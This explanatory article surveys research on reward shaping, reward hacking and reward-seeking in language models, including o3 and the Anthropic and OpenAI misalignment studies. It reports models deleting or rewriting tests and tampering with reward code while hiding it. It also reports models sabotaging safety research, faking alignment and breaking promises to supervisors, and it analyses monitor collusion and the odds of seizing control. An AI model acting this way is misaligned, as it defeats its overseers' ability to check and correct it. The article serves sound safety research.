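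If training ends altogether, the policy stays as it is. If training continues on the original reward alone, the old behaviour can return. Suppose a penalty has taught the coding agent to work honestly, and the developer then removes the penalty. Deleting the test earns 1 again and honest work still averages 0.3, so the incentive to delete returns at once. The behaviour returns more slowly, because the agent now rarely deletes tests. In the two-action model from earlier, with a learning rate of 1, the probability of deletion takes about 155 steps to rise from 1% to 50%, and about 1,450 steps to rise from 0.1% to 50%.

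The new behaviour can last if it has come to earn more of the original reward than the old behaviour would. Bottman and Oblomkov's models stayed mostly honest after the reward for honesty was cut, because practice had made them better at finding bugs. Similarly, when an exploration bonus fades, the agent keeps what it discovered if the discovery earns original reward.

Few experiments on language models remove an added reward and track the behaviour afterwards. Dynalize, Baldo and colleagues' method, does so as a side effect, because it drops penalties on habits that have disappeared. Over 200 steps of training on fiction, it reintroduced one of 15 penalties, the one on excessive length, which it first added at step 25 and added again at step 45. It reintroduced none of the 20 counselling penalties, but it never dropped those on the most common habits, so the runs did not test whether the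 habits most likely to return would do so.

Removing the reward for particular habits did not end the hacking either. Baldo and colleagues retrained the counselling reward model on about 15,000 extra comparisons that marked the listed habits as worse. Training against the new reward model again raised the score it gave while quality fell, and most of the habits were different from those listed. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that return to hacking on coding tasks when honest solutions earn too little reward.

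A penalty may also be less effective at undoing a behaviour than at preventing it. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about videos. The added penalty applied to correct answers that stayed the same when the video's frames were shuffled, a sign that the model was not following events. Without the penalty, the share of test answers that shuffling left unchanged jumped from about 0.77 to 0.91, mostly between steps 16 and 24. Applying the penalty for 50 steps brought the share down to 0.60 when it started before the jump, but left it between 0.78 and 0.88 when it started afterward.

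Fifty steps may have been too few. In a longer run with the penalty on from the start, the share first rose to 0.89 and later fell to 0.67. At that weight, a correct answer that ignored the order of the frames earned 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1, which may help explain why accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.61. Xu did not raise the penalty and then lower it again, so the study does not show whether the shortcut would have come back.

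### Does training spring back?

Developers often train a model again for a different purpose. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that this further training tends to pull the model back towards what it learned in pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which it learns to predict ordinary text. They call this elasticity.

Ji and colleagues measure how closely a model fits a dataset by how much the model can compress it. A model that predicts a text well can store it in few bits, because likely words get short codes. The compression rate is the length of the encoded text divided by its original length, so a lower rate means a closer fit. Ji and colleagues consider a model that fits a large dataset (pretraining) and a small one (alignment training), and then add a little data of a third kind. They prove that the fit to each dataset changes at a rate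 inversely proportional to the dataset's size. If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the new data disturbs the fit to the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker one further.

The theorem assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data. It also treats the model as an ideal compressor of all the datasets together, so the order of training doesn't affect the result.

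Ji and colleagues first tested the idea by training three Llama models on examples in three equal stages and saving a copy after each. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, although the smallest difference was 0.1719 against 0.1721. In a second test, they trained other models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe answers or negative reviews. The models trained on more safe or positive examples started out better, deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

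The second experiment shows how easily someone can deliberately reverse alignment training. It does not show that a model returns to its earlier behaviour on its own, because the later examples trained it to do the opposite of what the alignment training had taught.

Misbehaviour can be just as easy to reverse. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, leads it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced this in GPT-4o with 6,000 examples of insecure code (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Further training on 120 examples of secure code cut misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice cut them to 0.5%, even though it had nothing to do with code.

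The model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code, the original habit, than the model trained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues caution that light retraining may not fix other forms of misalignment.

These findings are compatible with elasticity, which would also predict that GPT-4o returns easily to its earlier behaviour, because six thousand examples are few compared with all its previous training. In both studies, a small amount of later training undid the effect of a small amount of earlier training, whether the earlier training was good or bad.

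Neither result shows how large an added reward must be. A reward can reinforce the desired answer only once the model produces it, while a supervised example provides that answer directly. The formula for elasticity is based on the number of examples, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training data, and the formula has no term for the weight of a reward. The 120 examples were also introduced after the training on insecure code had ended, whereas an added reward usually has to work while the original reward is still reinforcing the old behaviour.

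### When cheating spreads to other tasks

Early evidence on whether rewarded cheating spreads came from artificial tasks. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, published in 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, from agreeing with a user's politics to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a task it had not been trained on, in which it could edit the code that computed its reward. The model edited that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in seven of these it also changed the tests to hide the edit. A model without the earlier training never edited the code in 100,000 attempts.

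Denison and colleagues mixed ordinary requests into the training and used a model of human preferences to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies. This added reward did not prevent the tampering. Retraining the model not to game the early tasks reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

A later Anthropic study replaced the invented tasks with real ones and found far more frequent misbehaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues started from a pretrained model and taught it ways to cheat on coding tests, through either synthetic documents or prompts. One trick was to make the program exit with a success signal before the tests ran. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks where such tricks worked.

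As the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved more on unrelated tests, in ways that had earned no reward in training. When working on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Its reasoning involved pretending to be aligned in about half its responses to a simple question about its goals. It also cooperated with malicious users.

Penalising the cheating prevented the wider misbehaviour too, because the model never settled into cheating. A penalty applied only to coding tasks can therefore change behaviour in other situations. But the penalty has to stop the cheating itself, and the experiments on small models show that this is difficult when the monitor makes systematic mistakes.

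Correcting the model afterwards was less effective. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the cheating model RLHF safety training with ordinary chat prompts. It then behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and acts over many steps. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved. Using more varied prompts in the safety training worked better.

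How far misalignment spread also depended on how the training prompt described cheating. When one added line presented cheating as acceptable in that setting, the model still cheated in over 99% of attempts, but misalignment in other situations fell by 75% to 90%. This technique, called inoculation prompting, leaves the reward unchanged. One explanation is that the model learns to break rules in general when it cheats against the developer's wishes, but not when it has permission to cheat.

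Wang and colleagues found some support for this explanation in the OpenAI study. They identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to types of character, including one they call a toxic persona. This pattern was active in every model with emergent misalignment that they examined, and suppressing it reduced the misalignment. o3-mini also became broadly misaligned when a grader rewarded it for bad advice, so reward alone could produce the effect. But learning to cheat does not always cause such broad misalignment. An OpenAI model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks scored 0% on the study's main misalignment test, although it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

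### Carrying over the penalty

Cheating also spreads to new tasks in smaller models, and researchers have measured how far a penalty carries over in these models. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, used the same number puzzle as Ward and colleagues, in which a model can rewrite the program that checks its answer. They first trained models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to cheat. After reinforcement learning on the puzzle, they tested the models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Of the solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed the visible tests, 38% cheated, compared with 3% before any of this training. The model had cheated on the puzzle by rewriting the checker, but on HumanEval it wrote programs that simply returned the expected outputs.

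Penalties on the puzzle reduced cheating on the other problems, and larger penalties reduced it more.

| Test | Cheating without a penalty | With the largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 38% | 15% |
| LeetCode problems | 14% | 3% |

The largest penalty was 0.75, so cheating still earned 0.25, while an honest failure earned nothing. Honest work therefore earned more on average only if the model succeeded more than a quarter of the time. Removing the cheating examples before reinforcement learning worked even better on the puzzle itself, keeping cheating near zero throughout.

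Khalifa and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, by telling the model about the loophole during training. The model cheated nearly every time with this instruction, but almost never after the instruction was removed. But honest success fell early in training and only partly recovered, whereas it kept improving under the penalties. When Ward and colleagues tried inoculation on the puzzle, it reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

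Training a model to cheat in one way can make it cheat in other ways that a detector for the first kind may miss. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or flattering agreement, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised the gaming of coding tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, detectors trained on sycophancy and tested on padded answers, or the reverse, scored 0.75 to 0.77. Detectors transferred between code gaming and either of those behaviours scored only 0.55 to 0.62. A penalty that relied on a sycophancy detector would therefore do little about the code gaming that sycophancy training had caused.

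### Rewarding good behaviour somewhere else

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether rewarding good behaviour on some prompts protects a model on others. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution, a set of rules that included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They used documents, examples and finally a reward from a judge that checked answers against the rules.

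The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rules. In one test, a model earned reward for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, and lost reward for answering the same requests in plain form. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests rewritten this way, up from 8%. The models trained on a constitution had reached 60% by then, and had nearly caught up by step 120. When the constitution reward continued on some of the other prompts, the figure at step 120 was only 65%. Removing the rule about harm from the constitution made little difference to the delay, so that rule did not cause it.

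The rewarded behaviour mostly didn't spread to other forms of request. The original model became somewhat more willing to answer harmful requests rewritten as code, but barely more willing to answer plain ones or ones recast as stories. Training rewarded harmful answers in one form and penalised them in another, so the model could learn to tell the two apart. The constitution reward had the same weakness because it applied to other prompts, where the model could earn it and still collect the reward for harmful answers.

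In the second test, Khursheed and colleagues trained the models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. On one set of impossible problems, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The constitution models also learned to cheat, and continuing the constitution reward did not reduce their cheating. The earlier training lasted best on short writing tasks, which were unlike the coding tasks and where the new reward did not apply. On these, the constitution models still cheated less than the original model after the same training.

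Khursheed and colleagues review other work with mixed results on how long the effects of such training last. The effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under later reinforcement learning for capabilities. However, a small share of conflicting examples erased some effects of alignment training done before the final training stages.

How developers use good examples also matters. *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, compares seven methods of preserving alignment while training a model on something else, all with supervised learning. In the main test, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice while trying to keep it well behaved on every other subject. They had about 300 examples of good behaviour. Mixing these into the training data made general behaviour slightly worse. Giving them more weight improved it, but the model then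 learned the medical task less well.

Applying a KL penalty only to the same examples gave a better trade-off and left the model free to change on the medical data. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, also did well. One reader was surprised by the gap, because a KL penalty should have a similar effect to adding more examples if the original model wrote them. The gap may arise because a model can memorise a few hundred answers, while the penalty also keeps the probabilities of the alternatives close to their original values.

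The methods ranked differently in a second test. A small Gemma model practised finding greatest common divisors on data in which users who proposed an answer were always right. It got better at mathematics but also learned to agree with users who were wrong. The good examples showed the model correcting false claims about capital cities. The most successful method removed the part of each update that would have affected these examples, although results varied widely between runs. Azarbal and colleagues also found that only corrections about common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that subject.

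## Will a trained agent change its behaviour to collect an added reward?

In the cases so far, an added reward changed an agent by reinforcing something the agent had already done. But an employee who hears about a bonus may start working for it before anyone has received one. A trained agent could do the same if it were reward-seeking, meaning that it chose actions because it expected reward for them.

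Suppose the coding agent reads in a project file that the program scoring its work now gives an extra 0.5 for well-commented code. If training has given the agent only skills and habits that make tests pass, this information has no special effect on it. A reward-seeking agent starts writing comments at once, so the bonus can affect its behaviour before any well-commented code has turned up in a training sample.

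### Why reward may not become a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning will not usually produce agents whose main goal is reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably rather get the reward without finishing the task than finish the task without getting the reward.

A robot might learn to put rubbish in a bin from a person who presses a button each time it succeeds. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the success, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Eventually the robot is capable enough to understand what the button does and that it could press the button itself. But its training has reinforced decisions about rubbish, never decisions made for the sake of the button, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to press it. If the robot aims to clear rubbish, it even has a reason not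 to, because it can foresee that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing and gradually make it stop clearing rubbish. It might still try to control the button to stop people from changing its goals, but it would then be seeking power rather than reward.

One objection is that theorems guarantee that certain learning methods find the policy with the highest return. Turner replies with the example of a drug that would be enormously rewarding but is on the other side of the world. Value iteration, which repeatedly updates the estimated value of every state from the values of neighbouring states, would carry the drug's high value back to the agent's current state, and the agent would set off to get it. Real agents do not learn about every state in this way, and one that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so the theorems do not apply to them.

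Another objection is that training selects agents for getting a lot of reward. Turner accepts this but points out that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, the agent earns the same reward whether it seeks reward, the goal or red objects. Similarly, evolution selected animals for passing on their genes but did not produce animals that care only about that.

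Turner also mentions reward shaping as the most prominent counterexample to the idea that a reward expresses what the designer ultimately wants. For example, the soccer player's potential-based reward for gaining the ball is meant to change how the agent learns, and the designer would gain nothing if the agent came to value the reward itself.

The argument allows exceptions. An agent that happens to press the button early in training will press it more often, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand its effects. If an agent already thinks about reward when it acts, training will reinforce those thoughts. Training on a wide range of tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, might also strengthen thinking about reward more than any one skill, because such thinking is useful in every task. Turner had not analysed agents that start as pretrained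 language models, and in 2023 limited the claim to policy-gradient methods that do not learn to predict the environment, such as PPO.

Several of these exceptions matter for current language models. These models are trained on text about reward and grading before reinforcement learning begins, they often reason in words before acting, and they train on many kinds of task. A model can therefore reason about its grader on an early task and do well, which would reinforce that way of reasoning.

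### Buttons that offer one per cent more

A reader of Turner's essay proposed a thought experiment about agents that could gain slightly more by controlling their reward than by doing their task. An agent moves around a grid that it can see in full. It first completes or fails a simple task near where it starts. Later, in another part of the grid, an automatic system sets a group of buttons, and their pattern at the end of the episode determines the reward by a rule that is not obvious. The system sets the buttons so that the reward matches the agent's result on the task in 99% of episodes and is random in the other 1%.

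An agent that has mastered the task therefore gets nearly all the available reward. If it also learned the rule, it could earn up to about 1% more by going to the buttons and correcting the pattern whenever necessary.

To see what this involves, suppose that every reward is 0 or 1 and that half of the random rewards are 1. An agent that completes the task with probability s then earns on average

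0.99s + 0.005

With s at 1, this is 0.995, so resetting the buttons every time is worthwhile only if the agent gets the pattern right in more than 99.5% of episodes. With s at 0.4, the task earns 0.401. If half of all patterns give a reward, an agent earns more, 0.5, by ignoring the task and setting the buttons at random. An agent that encounters the buttons before it has learned the task may therefore never learn it. An agent that has already learned the task well would lose reward during its first attempts at the buttons.

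The reader made different predictions for three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Trained purely by gradient descent | Almost always learns the task and never the buttons if random patterns usually give very bad rewards. If random patterns do little harm, a sizeable share of agents play with the buttons instead of doing the task, and slowly learn good patterns |
| Model-based, such as EfficientZero | A sizeable share learn to use the buttons even if mistakes are very costly |
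| Built to explore, such as Agent57 | Much more likely to investigate the buttons, learn the rule and collect the extra 1% |

A model-based agent learns to predict the results of its actions and uses the predictions to choose between plans. The reader suggested that the share of these agents that use the buttons might depend on how well they had learned the easy task and how much going to the buttons differs from doing the task.

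The type of agent also affects how much the size of the gain matters. In the two-action model of policy-gradient training, a rare behaviour takes 100 times as long to become common when it earns 0.01 more than the alternative as when it earns 1 more. An agent that accurately predicts both returns and picks the higher one can switch at once, even for a gain of 0.01.

Turner found these predictions reasonable. Turner claims that an agent that has not pressed the reward button early in training will not want to press it once it can understand what the button does. The reader disagreed about agents like Agent57, arguing that they would press the button as soon as they worked out how. The reader thought that the changes that let an agent succeed at *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are rare, are much the same as those that make it behave as if reward motivated it. An exploration bonus might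 then make an agent more likely to pursue other rewards that it discovers, as well as helping it find the original one.

### Why training might favour reward-seeking

In 2022, Turner reported knowing of no detailed account of how training would produce agents that mainly pursue reward. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers one. It starts from the observation that agents with very different motives can behave equally well in training. An agent might have a separate habit for each kind of task, each of which happens to earn reward, or it might have the single goal of earning reward, which works on every task. Training reinforces each habit only on its own kind of task, but it reinforces the single goal on all of them. Training may also favour the single goal because it is simpler.

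A schemer is an agent that behaves well in training only to protect some long-term goal of its own. It also has a single goal, but it needs extra reasoning to check whether good behaviour still serves that goal. In training it always does, so Redwood Research expects that this reasoning might gradually disappear, leaving an agent that simply seeks reward.

Turner's point about the red object still applies. When doing the task and getting the reward always coincide, a reward-seeking agent earns no more than one that cares about the task, so Redwood Research's argument must rest on simplicity and on how often training reinforces each motive. But a reward-seeking agent can earn more when the reward is flawed, for example by working out what will pass a coding task's incorrect tests instead of solving the task as intended. Redwood Research considers the outcome far from certain, and suggests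 that inoculation prompting could help an agent with good motives earn close to the maximum reward.

Reward is also only one of the goals such an agent might have. Redwood Research calls an agent a fitness-seeker if its goal is reward or something close to it that makes its behaviour survive training. The exact goal affects how the agent would respond to an added reward. A fitness-seeker that cares about reward in the current episode should take any bonus it expects to receive before the episode ends, but one that cares about influence after deployment would turn down the bonus if taking it made developers less likely to deploy the model.

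A third kind of agent cares only about the return that follows its current action. When a language model gets a single reward at the end, this makes no difference, because every action has the same return. But developers could add an approval term to each action's return during training, giving each action its own incentive, and then set the term to zero for real work. Redwood Research thinks the resulting agent might be just as useful and less dangerous, because it is hard to seize power with a single action.

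Developers could look for reward-seeking with what Redwood Research calls honest tests, in which they truthfully offer an agent full control over its own training inside an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An agent that cares only about reward in the current episode should accept, even if it knows that developers may then decide not to deploy it, while an agent that wants influence should refuse. If developers train the agent not to accept, it may learn to distrust the offer, or to seek influence instead of reward, which is harder to detect.

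Distrust may be a problem even without such training. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had studied OpenAI's reasoning model o3 near the end of its main reinforcement learning recalls that many people dismissed the model as merely seeking reward on the current episode. Honest tests could not settle whether they were right, because almost anything the researchers tried led the model to reason at length about the test's real purpose, and that reasoning could be interpreted in nearly any way.

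### Small rewards that are certain

Developers could keep a reward-seeking agent cooperative by giving it reward. One proposal is to satisfy any unintended preference that costs little to satisfy, as long as the AI hasn't been caught undermining its developers' control. For instance, an AI might want a reward of 1 for each task but not care whether the resulting update affects the deployed model. Developers could then give it that reward, compute the update and discard it. Doing this for every output would add about 70% to the cost of running the model. A small additional reward for doing the task well would preserve some incentive to do so.

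The size of the guaranteed reward then matters less than its certainty. Suppose the AI could try to seize control of its reward. Success has probability q and gives it a reward of 1, while failure gives it 0. If it cooperates, it gets a reward of U, provided that the developers keep their promise, which it believes they will do with probability c. Seizing control is the better choice only if

q > cU

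If the promised reward U is 0.99 and the AI is certain it will receive it, the attempt needs more than a 99% chance of success to be the better choice. If the AI thinks it has only a 50% chance of receiving the reward, an attempt with a 50% chance of success is already slightly better. Raising the promised reward from 0.99 to 1 hardly changes this threshold, but raising the AI's trust from 50% to 90% raises it to 89%.

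This depends on the AI having little use for more reward than developers can offer. If seizing control could bring a reward of 1,000, and the AI valued that 1,000 times as much as a reward of 1, then a one in a thousand chance of success would outweigh a certain 0.99. Developers would therefore have to find out what the AI wants by offering it real choices between a sure reward and a gamble on the maximum. If it prefers the gamble however large the sure reward is, they could pay it with a lottery instead, giving the maximum reward with probability

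U + (1 − U) × task score

and nothing if they catch it subverting control. With U at 0.9, an AI that scores 0.5 on its task has a 95% chance of the maximum.

The main argument for the proposal is that it removes a reason to hide misbehaviour. The experiments with monitors showed that penalising detected cheating can favour cheating that the monitor misses. An AI that already has nearly all the reward it wants has little to gain from cheating, whether or not the monitor would catch it. If the wish to score well had been making its work careless or dishonest, the AI might also do better on tasks where people cannot check the result, such as AI safety research.

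But an AI that gets most of its reward regardless of quality may try less hard. Developers could train it further to restore its effort, but this might also make the guaranteed reward less satisfying, so that it no longer secures cooperation. A more serious concern is the effect on the AI's other motives. If 90% of its motivation is reward, satisfying that desire could leave it acting almost entirely on the other 10%, which might be a desire to be helpful or a desire for long-term power. Developers would need to know which, and the AI may not tell them. When the proposal's author tried the idea on Claude Opus 4.6, offering charitable donations among other things, the model generally denied having such preferences.

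The proposal also fails once an AI is nearly certain it could take control, because q then exceeds any threshold. Its author presents it as a way to get more trustworthy help from early systems. Some critics would prefer that developers pause until they can train AIs without the unintended preferences.

An AI might also receive offers from someone other than its developers. Redwood Research considers a model that monitors another copy of itself. If the monitor cares only about its own reward, it should report the copy's misbehaviour, because it gains nothing by staying silent and could lose reward. But the copy might promise to reward the monitor for its silence after taking over. More speculatively, an AI that cares about reward beyond the current episode might help with a takeover because it expects future AIs to reward it. In both cases the AI would have to weigh the reward by how likely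 it is to arrive, as it does with a reward promised by its developers.

### A reward the model has only read about

At least one model has ignored a user's request because of a reward it merely noticed. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, asked a late training version of o3 for a random odd number. The input also contained an apparently stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents this as an illustration, not a measure of how often this happens.

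Mentioning a reward in the prompt is an unreliable test because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. In some trials, a model chose what users preferred because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. The full study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), therefore changed what models believed about their grader by training them to predict the text of invented documents, such as news articles, textbooks and company memos, as in pretraining. The documents described what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond. The models never received the rewards described, so any change in behaviour could not come from reinforcement by the new reward.

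Suppose the documents described only a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python. A model that then wrote more of them might be seeking reward, or it might have concluded that users like them too. To separate these explanations, Højmark and colleagues paired the grader with another authority that wanted the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

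share of answers with comprehensions in the first copy − share in the second

A positive difference means the model favours the grader over users, and a negative difference means the reverse. Each belief took about 4,600 documents, so each copy read about 9,200, totalling 20 million tokens.

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints, which are versions of o3 saved at successive points in its reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. They used three coding style choices (comprehensions, quotation marks and error handling) and four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law). Testing every pair of authorities on each style choice, in both directions, required 36 trained copies of each checkpoint.

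The model's preference for the grader over each of the other authorities grew during training, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. Its preferences among users, leadership and EU law changed relatively little, so it had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described. The growth in preference for the grader was large and nearly steady on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but smaller and less certain on two of the other main task sets.

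The researchers then tested a more serious choice. To get permission to start a coding task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it cannot finish the task without that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swaps these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards honesty |
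|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief about what the grader rewarded multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing changed little, and most of the difference came from learning that it rewarded honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model more honest, perhaps because both discussed honesty at length. On another test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to regulators, the difference was again small early in training and large later.

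This is encouraging for a developer who wants an added reward for honesty to work, because the late model changed its behaviour a great deal after merely learning of such a reward, without collecting it. The worry is that its honesty would then depend on its continuing to believe that the grader rewards honesty. The experiment varied what the grader rewarded but not how much, so it does not show how large an expected reward has to be to change a model's choice.

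Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to models that Redwood Research had trained to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On short Python problems, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for a model based on gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for one based on Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention editing tests, so learning to cheat this way appears to have made the models more attentive to graders in general. To check the method further, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known authority. The method mostly identified the right authority, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

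These results show that some language models act on what they expect a grader to reward. But a model that breaks a promise in order to finish its task is not a reward optimizer in Turner's sense unless it also prefers reward to finishing the task. One commenter on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* doubts that o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it could, and thinks it wants to solve the task only in certain kinds of coding context. The commenter thinks the evidence makes it less likely that training produces pure reward optimizers, but more likely that it makes capable AIs at least partly fitness-seeking.

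The rise during o3's training may not be typical. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which automatic checks such as tests determine the reward. Anyone can examine vigji's result because the code, the documents and every output are public, whereas OpenAI has not released o3's checkpoints.

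The two experiments used the same basic method but differed in ways that could affect the result. OpenAI's four checkpoints show a trend within one training run, while the Olmo test compares models from before and after a whole stage of training. The researchers retrained all of o3's parameters on the documents, but vigji trained only adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters. Adapters alone probably don't explain why the effect was missing from vigji's test, because Højmark and colleagues also used them for gpt-oss-120b and found large differences.

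The documents may matter more. Højmark and colleagues had to revise theirs extensively before the method worked reliably, and found that models could recall the new facts when asked but often failed to use them in a task. They warn that finding no effect on a new model could mean either that the model is not reward-seeking or that the documents did not work well enough. The effect may also be small in some models, as it was in Kimi K2.5 even after training had taught it to cheat.

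RLVR seems to make Olmo more alert to being tested. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, about three more weeks of RLVR roughly doubled how often a 32-billion-parameter version mentioned that it might be under evaluation. If vigji's result holds, a model can become more aware of evaluation without becoming more willing to do what it thinks the grader rewards.
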